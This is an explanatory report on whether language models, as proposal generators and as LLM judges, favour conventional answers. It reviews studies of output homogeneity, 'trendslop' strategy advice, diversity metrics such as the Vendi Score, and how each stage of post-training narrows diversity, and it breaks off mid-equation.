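# Do language models favour conventional proposals, as advisers and as judges, and does that limit novelty?

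## What does it mean for a language model to be conservative?

A language model produces text by predicting which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next, one token at a time. People ask language models for business plans, research ideas, policy options and everyday advice, and increasingly use other language models to score, rank and filter the results. Because these models learned from what people have usually written, they might favour what people usually suggest, both when they propose and when they judge. Whether they do, and how many good but unusual proposals are lost as a result, depends partly on what "conservative" means.

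Suppose a town library wants more teenagers to visit. The director asks one model for twenty proposals, and a second model scores each for cost, feasibility, likely effect and originality. Software ranks the proposals by score and shows the director only the top one, a weekly gaming evening. One of the nineteen proposals the director never sees would give teenagers the keys and a budget for Friday nights. The director can't tell from the gaming proposal alone whether it ranked first on merit or because of a bias towards conventional proposals.

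The generator is the model that drafts, and the large language model (LLM) judge is the model that scores. Each usually began as a base model, which a developer trained only to predict text. Post-training then turned the base model into an assistant. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) follows two model families through the usual steps, in which the model first imitates example answers and then learns from pairs of answers where one ranks above the other. Either step could push a model toward typical answers, depending on who wrote the examples and who ranked the answers.

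The library's list of criteria is a rubric, and a judge can apply one in two ways. In pointwise judging, it scores one item alone. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge writes out its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two items and picks the better one. The same rubric can serve both. In *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026), a pointwise judge makes one judgment per criterion and gives a score from 1 to 5, while a pairwise judge makes two judgments per criterion, one for each candidate, before it states a preference. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) attribute the growing interest in rubrics to their use in training models on tasks where answers are hard to verify. Judging proposals is such a task, since there is no answer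 key for how to get teenagers into a library.

A rubric can also cover novelty directly. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduces RINoBench, a benchmark in which the judge receives a novelty rubric, a research idea and a set of related works, and returns a score with a written justification.

### Five separate claims

Someone who calls a language model system conservative may mean that the generator repeats itself, that different generators give the same answer, that the judge prefers familiar text, that the judge avoids extreme scores, or that the whole pipeline discards unusual candidates. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

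If the director asked the same model fifty times and nearly always got the gaming evening, the generator would be repeating itself. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measure this repetition by drawing fifty answers to one question and converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. They then average the similarity over all pairs of answers. A high average does not by itself show that a model is repetitive, because any two sensible answers to one question share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that sameness has to be judged against a proper baseline. One baseline is the similarity between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas. Another, harder to collect, is the similarity among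 human answers. If most librarians would also suggest a gaming evening, the model may just be reproducing a human habit.

Agreement between models is separate from repetition within one model, and it determines whether asking a second vendor helps. One model might always propose gaming evenings and another always propose homework clubs. Each is repetitive, but together they offer a choice. Alternatively, both might range widely over the same forty stock ideas, in which case the second would add little. Agreement can be measured by how similar different models' answers are, again compared with a baseline, such as how often two people working separately would agree.

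Familiarity bias is a property of the judge. A judge "prefers" a text if it gives that text a higher score or a higher probability of selection. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) hypothesise that judges favour text they find easy to predict. A correlation between predictability and score would not establish a bias, since garbled text is hard to predict and deserves its low score. They therefore group pairs of answers by how much the two differ in predictability, and check within each group whether the judge picks the more predictable answer more often than human raters do. An evaluator also has to show each pair in both orders, because some judges favour whichever answer is in a particular position.

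Nik Khah and Bahreini also hold length fixed and check beforehand that the judge can distinguish a story from the same words in random order. If a judge fails this check, its scores are weak evidence of its taste. Testers also can't assume that a judge's bias favours convention. *BiasScope* (2026) uses the term "novelty bias" for the opposite fault, in which a judge overvalues information because it is new or unusual.

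Middle-score bias is a judge's tendency to give scores near the middle of a scale and rarely at either end. Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) describe it in *Think-Probe-Respond* for novelty ratings from 1 to 5. Outside novelty research, the usual name is central tendency bias, which *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) uses for models that grade clinical tests. Testing for the bias requires expert scores for the same items and a comparison at each score level, such as how many of the ideas that experts rate 5 also get a 5 from the judge. Average error can hide the bias because a judge that always answers 3 is never wrong by more than two points.

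This bias raises the scores of derivative ideas as well as lowering those of startling ones, and it doesn't necessarily change which proposal wins. A judge that squeezes every score into the range from 3 to 4 but keeps the order still sends the same proposal to the director. The winner can change when scores are whole numbers and half the proposals tie, because some other criterion, or chance, then decides.

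Finally, a pipeline can discard unusual candidates even if no single component looks badly biased, because small losses at each filter add up. Discussion can also narrow the range of candidates, as in multi-agent debate, where several model instances read and revise each other's answers before one answer is chosen. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the spread among participants' answers within one debate from the spread among the final answers of many independent debates. Measuring the spread among final answers requires repeated runs, since each run produces only one.

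For the library, the useful evidence would be a record, over many runs, of all twenty drafts and the stage at which each rejected draft was dropped. If the pipeline drops unusual drafts more often than ordinary drafts of equal merit, it is rejecting them for being unusual.

### Novelty, diversity, merit and fashion

The phrase "of equal merit" matters because several properties of proposals are often confused. Novelty is how far a proposal departs from what is already known or usually suggested. Diversity is how much the items in a set differ from one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) treats quality and novelty as properties of a single idea, similarity as a property of a pair, and diversity as a property of a set.

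Their example has three products for students. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser are similar, while a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack is very different from both. Adding the strap makes the set more diverse, but the strap isn't novel if shops already sell ones like it. Twenty variations on one original idea would be novel but not very diverse.

Novelty also depends on what an idea is compared with. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes local novelty, measured against the papers supplied to the model, from global novelty, measured against further papers found by web search. An idea can score high on one and low on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) credits Margaret Boden with a related philosophical distinction between what is new to its creator and what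 is new in history. Calculus was new to Newton whether or not Leibniz developed it first. Similarly, the Friday-night plan might be new to the director but already routine in another country.

Merit is whether the proposal is any good, which can't be inferred from its novelty. The usual definition of creativity requires a product to be both new and valuable. Kant's remark that "there can be original nonsense" is the standard argument for the value condition. Some philosophers reject this condition. Alison Hills and Alexander Bird, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to serve its purpose, and hold that it may still be creative. This dispute matters little for evaluating proposals, provided that evaluators record novelty and merit separately.

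Kim and Runco (2026), in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, object to adding scores for originality and utility, because a high score on one can then make up for a failure on the other. An aeroplane made of cinder blocks might score 1 for originality and 0 for utility. Its average is 0.5, the same as that of a product that scores 0.5 on both. With equal weights, their alternative is to multiply the two scores and take the square root, which gives the aeroplane 0 and the other product 0.5.

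A judge that rejects novel proposals is not necessarily biased, because many novel proposals are bad. A test for bias has to compare proposals that are equally good but differ in novelty.

A recommendation is fashionable when it is widely endorsed at a particular moment, whether or not it is cautious. If a model told every library to replace its reading room with a virtual-reality studio because everyone was talking about such studios, the advice would be conventional but reckless, whereas keeping the card catalogue would be cautious advice that is out of fashion. Conservatism here means closeness to the familiar, widely endorsed answer, so financial risk is not a substitute measure of it.

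### Surprise score and Vendi Score

Two measures recur in research on these questions. The first, the surprise score, measures how predictable a text is to a given model, which Nik Khah and Bahreini call the reader. The reader takes the text one token at a time, and an evaluator records the probability it gave to the token that came next. The surprise at that token is the negative natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats. The surprise score is the average over all tokens, so a lower score means the text is more predictable to the reader.

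Suppose a text has four tokens and the reader gave each a probability of 0.5. Each token's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of 0.5, or about 0.69, so the text's score, which is the average surprise, is also 0.69. If the last token had a probability of only 0.01, its surprise would be 4.61 and the score would rise to 1.67. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the score, or 2.0 in the first case and about 5.3 in the second.

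Short texts can have a misleadingly high average surprisal per token, because opening tokens are hard to predict without knowing the topic and a short text has few later tokens to bring the average down. Nik Khah and Bahreini encountered this problem with a one-word story, "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token. They correct for it by putting the writing prompt before the story and averaging over only the story's tokens.

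Even with that repair, surprise is at best a rough proxy for novelty, because the score measures how improbable the wording is under one model. The score may be low for a radical proposal written in plain administrative prose, or high for a cliché written in tangled syntax.

*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) adapts a measure from ecology, the effective number of species in a population, to score a set of items. The evaluator chooses a similarity function that gives 1 for identical items and 0 for completely different ones, and fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair. Dividing K by n gives a matrix whose eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ (numbers that summarise the structure of the similarities) are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like the shares of species in a population. The Vendi Score is the exponential of their entropy, exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ). The following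 example calculates it for four answers.

| Set of four answers | Eigenvalues of K/4 | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one wholly different | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | about 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, wholly different from each other | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All wholly distinct | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

The embeddings of real answers to the same question are rarely completely dissimilar. Two answers with a similarity of 0.7 have a Vendi Score of about 1.5, even if a human reader would count them as two separate ideas, so scores are comparable only when they use the same similarity function. The score also doesn't measure quality or novelty. Four completely dissimilar answers score 4 even if they are all clichés or all nonsense, so Friedman and Dieng advise using the score alongside a measure of quality.

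### The novelty ceiling

A novelty ceiling is an upper limit on how unusual the final output of a generate-and-judge system can be, however good the unusual candidates are. It is stronger than a bias toward ordinary proposals, because a biased system still lets a good enough unusual proposal through occasionally, and more attempts will find it. A ceiling can come from the generator, if it never drafts anything more unusual than the limit, or from the judge, if it rejects everything that is.

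Even a modest bias in the judge can prevent unfamiliar proposals from ever winning when the scale has a maximum score. Suppose a judge scores proposals from 1 to 10 and takes two points off any unfamiliar one, so that none can score above 8. If the twenty drafts always include a competent, familiar proposal that scores 9, an unfamiliar one will always lose, however good it is.

How much harm this does depends on the aim. In a search for one discovery, only the best candidate counts, because the failures can be discarded. Terwiesch and colleagues therefore compare ideas to financial options, and repeat the innovation researchers' maxim that "variance is your friend". For example, if the quality of twenty ideas follows a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the best of them will average about 6.9. If the mean falls to 4.5 and the standard deviation doubles, the best will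 average about 8.2, although the typical idea is worse. This gain depends on a selector that can recognise the best idea. A selector that picks at random will average 5 from the first batch and 4.5 from the second.

For routine advice, by contrast, it matters most that nearly all the answers are sound. When thousands of people ask how to appeal a parking fine, each of them acts on the answer they get, and nobody benefits from a brilliant answer that went to someone else. Limiting how unusual the answers can be does little harm here and may prevent some bad ones.

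## Do language models recommend the same conventional things?

Business strategy is a harder case than a parking fine because the right answer differs from firm to firm. A discount grocer and a maker of surgical instruments, for example, shouldn't get the same advice about pricing. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) tested whether language models give different firms the same advice anyway.

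The researchers built the test from seven tensions, or either-or choices that managers face, such as whether to automate jobs or use technology to augment the people who do them. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere*, they ran 15,000 simulations on seven models, including GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and Grok, or about 300 for each model on each tension if they spread the runs evenly. The models mostly took the same side, although the researchers expected advice that fitted a firm to vary with its circumstances. The models chose differentiation (selling something distinctive) over commoditisation (selling a standard product, usually on price), augmentation over automation, and the long term over the short term. In many cases the preference stayed strong when the researchers reworded the question or asked for pros and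 cons. Adding detail about the company had limited effect.

The three preferences reflect fashion more than caution. Selling a standard product cheaply is a well-understood plan, and a cautious manager would put this year's cash ahead of the next decade's growth, yet the models prefer the opposite in both cases. The researchers attribute this to the connotations of words in the training text, where "commoditization" sounds outdated and "augmentation" sounds progressive. Choices between radical and incremental innovation, or between exploring new markets and exploiting existing ones, better distinguish fashion from caution because one option in each is plainly bolder. A cautious adviser would favour small improvements to existing products, while one that follows fashion could easily favour the bolder option.

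The either-or format may make the advice look more uniform than it is. A model that only slightly favours augmentation over automation may still recommend augmentation in every run, and its tally will then look the same as that of a model with a strong preference. ChatGPT sometimes recommended both options instead of choosing. Romasanta and colleagues warn managers against such hybrids because they lack focus, but ChatGPT's refusals to choose suggest that some of its preferences were weak.

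Questions without context cause a different problem, because an adviser who knows nothing about a firm has no reason to vary the advice. A constant answer to such a question therefore shows only the model's default. Whether the answer changes when a relevant fact changes matters more, and the evidence on this conflicts.

A pilot replication, *Strategy Trendslop as Parasitic Spontaneous Order*, tested GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four tensions. Each tension came in a generic version, one with details of a specific organisation, and one with an instruction to argue against the fashionable side. On the generic version, GPT-4o strongly favoured the fashionable side. Adding organisational details could reverse its recommendation, and raised its rate of direct answers from 72% to 98%. Claude favoured the fashionable side less and responded to the details about as strongly. But when instructed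 to argue against that side, it failed to comply in 75% of cases, compared with 27.5% for GPT-4o. This gap was widest when the instruction called for aggressive competition instead of collaboration.

The pilot had 240 runs, ten for each combination of model, tension and version, which is too few to outweigh 15,000 simulations. Still, a complete reversal is hard to explain if models ignore context. The results probably differ partly because the contexts contained different information. For example, a library director who mentions that the last bus leaves at six gives the model more reason to drop the evening event than one who mentions only the town's population. A stronger test would count how often a model picks the unfashionable option when strategy experts agree that it is right.

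### Everyday advice

Everyday questions can produce even more agreement. Neely (2026), in *When every AI model gives the same advice*, describes an experiment by Cody Collier, who put such questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. When Collier asked what to study, 90% of the answers were computer science. When he asked which book would change the reader's life, 73% named *Man's Search for Meaning*. When he asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that made a recommendation named an index fund, which holds a whole market's shares instead of a manager's selection. Because the 98% leaves out answers that made no recommendation, it doesn't measure how readily models make one.

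These were open questions, so the objection to forced choices doesn't apply, but the objection about context does. Collier sent the questions with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot) and no memory of the user. He found that specific details about the asker's situation changed the answers, as did giving the model a random number to choose with. Telling the models to avoid the obvious answer didn't help, because they then moved together to the same second answer. Ruling out the most conventional suggestion may therefore just produce the next most conventional one. An independent recount of Collier's data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

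Agreement looks weaker when the score covers more than the top answer. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) describes a web tool that asks twelve models for their top three of anything, from books to castles in Ireland. A model earns full credit for an item that it puts in the same place as the consensus of the other eleven, and half credit for a consensus item in the wrong place. Scores ran from 0.32 for Claude Haiku to 0.59 for DeepSeek, with an average of about 0.42. If the three places count equally, a model that named all three consensus items but put each in the wrong place would score 0.5, so the typical model shares only part of the consensus.

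The five Chinese models averaged 0.47 and the six American ones 0.38, though Alibaba's Qwen scored like an American model. Gemini suggested terracotta for an adult's bedroom, where the others suggested green, cream and greige. The tool's author found that such outlying answers were more often interesting than better, so disagreement is not in itself a sign of insight.

### When the standard answer is right

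One reply to Collier is that an index fund is good advice. Gupta (2026) writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* that finance professors have spent decades trying, with little success, to get the public to buy diversified index funds instead of individual stocks. A model that recommends index funds to nearly everyone gives the same advice as these experts.

There is also evidence that investors do better when they have access to this advice. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied a wealth-management platform for American investors that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The study linked investors' conversations with the assistant to their later trades. Because investors adopted the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare changes in holdings between those who had started using it and those who had not. Adoption raised investment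 in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points. It also reduced return loss, the expected return that an investor gives up through poor diversification at a given level of risk, by 0.43 percentage points on average and by 1.01 points for the least diversified portfolios. The comparison assumes that adopters' holdings would otherwise have changed in the same way as other investors' holdings. If that holds, less conventional advice would probably have served these investors worse.

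In AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?*, Emily Wenger, a Duke University professor who studies similarity between models, notes that people expect models to be alike in many respects, including using language properly and sticking to facts. When a question has a best answer, agreement may only show that several models have learned it.

Even in finance, though, the standard answer doesn't suit everyone. Vereckey reports in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* that AI encourages people to save more, diversify, and take less risk as they age, which is sound. But the advice often fails to adjust properly to shocks such as unemployment, when people need something different from the usual advice, and it lets portfolios drift where an adviser should rebalance them.

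The reply also doesn't explain why models recommend computer science. Diversifying makes sense for almost any investor, but the right subject to study depends heavily on the student's abilities and interests. Advice to study computer science may also get worse as more people follow it, because the extra graduates compete for the same jobs. The question about the book has no correct answer that could justify one book's 73% share. People might name the same book nearly as often, but we can't tell without human answers to the same question.

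Strategy advice loses the most value when it is shared, because its value depends partly on what competitors do. If every firm in a market asks the same few models how to stand out and adopts the same idea, none of them will stand out. Neely makes a similar point about market sizing, lists of risks and recommended moves, which used to cost a consulting fee and are now free to every competitor. Romasanta and colleagues make the more serious charge that the models' advice stays the same even when the facts that should decide it have changed.

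### Open-ended questions

Correctness matters less when someone asks for ideas or a poem, because there is no single right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, which measured similarity with embeddings, Jiang and colleagues drew 100 questions of this kind from real ChatGPT conversations and collected fifty answers to each from more than 70 models. KQED's examples include a request for a short poem about watching a sunset and one from a graduate student in Marxist theory who wanted ideas for a thesis on Gorz.

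By this measure, the models repeated themselves heavily. In 79% of the sets of answers from one model to one question, the average similarity between two answers was above 0.8, according to figures restated by Schaeffer and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing tokens that its inventors proposed to increase variety, but 81% of answer pairs still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their own test with fifteen newer models and twelve topics for metaphors. They found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model, which supports the original measurement.

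Jiang and colleagues pooled 1,250 answers to a question, fifty from each of 25 models, and picked out the fifty that were most alike. These came from about eight different models. If every model had kept entirely to its own ideas, all fifty would have come from one model, and if it had made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would have come from about 22, as in a random draw. Eight is closer to one than to 22, and nobody has worked out what the number would be for 25 writers who really did think differently, so the result is weak evidence that the models think alike.

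The baseline for the similarity scores is also a problem. Jiang and colleagues compared the scores with those for pairs of answers to different questions, which are typically about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues prefer a stricter baseline that pairs different ideas for the same question, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the researchers separated the ideas. Most of the gap between 0.11 and 0.8 therefore comes from answering the same question. But the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues found above 0.8 is still two to three times the share under the stricter baseline, so answering the same question doesn't explain all of the repetition.

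The text of the answers shows that repetition more clearly than the scores do. Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor involving time and described the answers as two clusters, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label each comparison from the text alone. In 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2% used the river, 3.3% used weaving, and the rest used a variety of rarer images. In their own 750 answers, 80.5% used the river. The two-cluster description was therefore wrong, but in this example it understated how much the most common idea dominated. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the river's share is not typical.

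Time as a river is also among the oldest human metaphors, so people might not do any better. Schaeffer and colleagues tested this in a small pilot but left out the results because they suspected that most of the paid respondents had used a language model.

Researchers have also compared language models with people on standard creativity tests. PsyPost's *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* describes a study in which Wenger and a colleague compared 22 models from various companies with 102 people, screened for bots and inattention. Wenger suspected that the models would resemble one another because companies train them on roughly the same internet text. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), which Wenger co-wrote, reports that in such comparisons models' answers earn creativity scores similar to people's or higher, but are substantially less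 diverse as a group.

One of the tests asks for words that are as unrelated as possible. In one study that Patel and colleagues cite, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of the models' lists. A single list containing "ocean" can look original, so the repetition is noticeable only across many lists. Even on single answers, models do not always do better than people. Another study they cite, with 9,198 people and 215,542 model responses, found that people did slightly better on average.

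These tests compare many models with many people, so they are directly relevant to whether to consult another model or another person. Their tasks are artificial, and listing unrelated words is very different from planning a library. But shared topic or format can't explain the pattern, because the people had the same tasks.

Counting distinct answers instead of averaging similarity also avoids the baseline problem. NoveltyBench (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a classifier to decide whether two answers are really different. Schaeffer and colleagues cite its finding that a system prompt asking for novelty was only marginally effective, and their own count of ideas supports it. This fits Collier's experience with asking for something other than the obvious.

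### The same content in different words

Embeddings can also mislead because a single one represents a whole answer. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate 90 pairs of answers for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.417 with the ratings of meaning, compared with 0.606 for a method that matched the answers sentence by sentence. For form, which covers features such as length and the use of lists, the correlation for embeddings was 0.140, too low to distinguish from chance. In one pair with an embedding similarity of 0.852, the raters gave 3 out of 5 for meaning and 1 out of 5 for form.

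They then measured 18 models with 25 different metrics, using 279 open-ended questions and at least thirty answers per model to each. For every metric they calculated the average distance between answers from the same model (D_intra), between answers from different models (D_inter), and between random pairs drawn from all questions and models (D_random). They combined these as

N = (D_random − D_inter) / (D_random − D_intra)

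N is 1 when answers from different models are as close as repeated answers from one model, and 0 when they are no closer than random pairs. The selected results below cover content, wording and manner.

| Metric | Same model | Different models | Random pair | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding of the whole answer | 0.101 | 0.176 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
| Sentence-by-sentence content | 0.263 | 0.321 | 0.559 | 0.805 |
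| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.837 | 0.939 | 0.992 | 0.341 |
| Way of closing the answer | 0.100 | 0.304 | 0.327 | 0.101 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that models say similar things in different words. The high values of N for content are inflated because random pairs mostly answer different questions, just as the weak baseline inflated the results of *Artificial Hivemind*. In raw terms, the embeddings of two answers from different models are 74% further apart than those of two answers from one model. For sentence-level content, the gap is 22%. A second vendor therefore adds some variety, but much of the visible difference will be in vocabulary, formatting and sign-offs, which doesn't help a director who wants a different proposal.

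Whether models appear to be becoming more alike also depends on the metric. Patel and colleagues studied 68 models from twelve providers, released between March 2023 and July 2026. They used the Alternate Uses Task, in which the model lists unconventional uses for an everyday object such as a shoe, and 100 of the open-ended questions from *Artificial Hivemind*. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average embedding distance between models from different providers fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the open-ended questions, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that no single model drove the trend, they recalculated it 1,000 times with different models representing each provider, and it was downward every time.

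Qiu and colleagues found a similar fall in embedding distance in fifteen models from five families, of 10.0% between 2024 and 2026, while the sentence-level distance between models rose by 9.6%. Newer models seem to give answers that are more alike overall but differ more in their specific points. This may partly explain the larger fall on the Alternate Uses Task, because Patel and colleagues embedded each list of uses as a single text, and two lists can have similar embeddings without sharing many uses.

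Repetition within a model has increased more clearly, with each model's answers becoming more alike on 17 of the 22 metrics that changed significantly. Differences between models changed significantly on 21 metrics and grew on 14 of them, but some of the largest increases were in manner, such as how an answer ends. Asking the same model again may therefore be a worse way to find a new idea than it was two years ago, and asking a different model may be somewhat better than embeddings suggest. Most of the models tested were small or inexpensive because the design required dozens of answers to every question, and the largest commercial models may behave differently.

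### Research ideas

Research proposals are closer to the decisions this report is about than metaphors or uses for a shoe, and they can be compared with published human work. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers from three machine learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier studies that probably led to its main idea. They gave nine models the titles and abstracts of those studies and asked each for a new idea, with a motivation and a method, so the human and model ideas started from the same literature.

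Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, sorted every idea into one of seven kinds of motivation and one of seven kinds of method. Its labels agreed closely with two researchers' labels on a test set of 150 papers. Bridging motivations, which propose to link disconnected bodies of work, accounted for 12.1% of the human ideas, while the models' share ranged from 47.1% to 64.2%. Methods that mainly combine or unify existing approaches accounted for 5.1% of the human ideas and between 22.5% and 38.7% of the models'.

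The researchers also measured how evenly each source spread its ideas over the categories, on a scale from 0 (every idea in one category) to 1 (perfectly even). For motivations, human ideas scored 0.926 and the models' ideas scored between 0.550 and 0.758. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to the human pattern, but more than a third of its ideas would have to be in a different motivation category to match it.

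A reader who saw only one proposal from a strong model would have no reason to suspect this narrowness, even though about half of the model's proposals were to build a bridge. The same annotator rated how precisely each idea identified a limiting factor, from 0 to 3, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.60 against 2.56 for the human papers. Claude's ideas also contained less boilerplate. Weaker models sometimes combined papers superficially, and the annotator flagged 20.6% of Qwen3-8B's ideas for this.

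The design probably exaggerates the difference. The models were instructed to identify research gaps across the supplied papers, which strongly encourages proposals that connect them. The human authors had no such instruction, and they had read other work, run experiments and noticed things that went wrong. The design also compared the models' first drafts with human ideas that had survived months of work and peer review.

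The human ideas came from thousands of research teams, while each model produced all of its 11,683 ideas alone. One researcher who had to write that many proposals would presumably fall into habits too. The result is therefore good evidence of what would happen to a field that took most of its ideas from one model, but weaker evidence that a model proposes a narrower range of ideas than an individual scientist would. Using several models would add only a little variety, because all nine lean toward the same kind of idea.

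Ideas can be similar to one another without repeating earlier work. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares research proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 1,136 human papers from 2026, with the earlier papers that the model could search. Every set of model proposals repeated the earlier literature less than the human papers did. The difference was largest for approaches and research plans, which human authors reused many times more often, and much smaller for problems and motivations. *IdeaTaste* cautions that this doesn't make the proposals more original than the published work. Scientists often reuse a method because it works, and a plan can be unlike anything in the literature because nobody would expect it to succeed. But the result is evidence against the simplest account of conservatism, in which models repeat what they have read. An evaluator who checked each proposal against past papers could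 pass them all without noticing that half were the same kind of idea.

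## Why would training push a model toward typical answers?

An assistant is trained first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to give answers that raters prefer. Many developers also train it on problems with checkable answers. Any of these steps can make typical answers more likely, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Text prediction

The first stage of training lowers the model's average log loss, a penalty that is larger when the model gives real text a lower probability. This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people wrote each continuation. If 60% of texts about teenagers and libraries suggest a gaming evening, 30% a homework club, and 10% giving teenagers the keys on Friday nights, the best the model can do is predict these ideas with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

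A base model that does this favours common answers only as much as people do, so one answer in ten should still be the keys. Lowering the temperature, a sampling setting, shifts probability toward likely tokens and makes the model's answers less varied than its sources. If each idea were a single token, a temperature of 0.5 would square the probabilities and rescale them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02.

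In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) argue that text prediction also loses the differences between people. A birdwatcher inventing a fitness product might think of a hiking app that follows migration routes, whereas a model merges everyone's knowledge into one distribution and draws from it in every session. But merging alone can't explain the lack of variety. If a model matched the population perfectly, a hundred separate answers from it would be as varied, on average, as one answer from each of a hundred randomly chosen people. Deng and colleagues' experiments vary the prompt rather than the training, so they don't show which stage of training is responsible.

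### Imitation of example answers

In the second stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict example answers in the same way, so with enough examples it should also copy their variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) measured how often two answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. They fine-tuned four small models on answers to three large social surveys. Three of the models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and with enough data all four came close to 1. On programming problems, some models started out more varied than human programmers and others less varied, and fine-tuning moved both groups toward the human level.

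In practice, though, the examples often come from a few other models. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tracked the effects in Olmo 3, an open model family with a copy published after each training stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, stories and contested questions of value, and measured diversity as the average embedding distance between answers. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

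| Olmo 3 version | Imitation | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | skipped | skipped | −7 | 93 |

The Think version lost most of its diversity when it was trained to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers from only two other models. The Instruct version started from Think's imitation-stage model and then imitated a broader set of examples, which recovered about 40% of the lost diversity. Skobelev and colleagues likewise found that imitation can widen a model's range as well as narrow it. But the two sets of examples also differed in content and format, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of models that supplied the examples made the difference.

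Some of the lost diversity had no value because it came from wrong answers. Where answers could be checked, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among the correct ones. Reduced diversity among correct answers accounted for less than 10% of the loss on one set of programming problems, 57–64% on mathematics, and 83% on a test of following instructions. Stories can't be divided this way because they have no correct answer. The effective number of distinct stories, measured by Vendi Score, fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a judge model preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

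Other model families seem to lose diversity at a different stage. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each question in a test of common misconceptions and counted the questions on which all ten fell into one cluster. In the Zephyr family, the share of such questions was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after imitation and 4.0% after preference training, so Liu attributes the loss to preference training. The share was 0.5% for the fully trained Tulu-3 and 28.5% for an assistant version of Qwen3, so severity depends heavily on the model and its training. Liu's count doesn't detect partial narrowing, since a model that went from ten different answers to two would still score 0%. Nik Khah and Bahreini used a more gradual measure, how predictable Zephyr's stories were to an outside model, and found that predictability rose mainly at the imitation stage.

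Chat templates, which mark whose turn it is, may also push models toward typical answers. Assistants learn to answer inside these templates, and *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) links them to a loss of diversity.

### Typicality bias in preference training

In the third stage, raters compare pairs of answers. A reward model usually turns their choices into scores, so that a larger gap in score means a higher probability that raters prefer the better-scoring answer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that part of this score has nothing to do with quality. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what is familiar and to trust what is easy to read. If raters share this typicality bias, the reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

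r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, π_ref is the probability that the base model gives that answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The paper adds a noise term that depends only on the prompt and later cancels out.

Training then looks for a new distribution π that earns a high reward without moving too far from the base model. It maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

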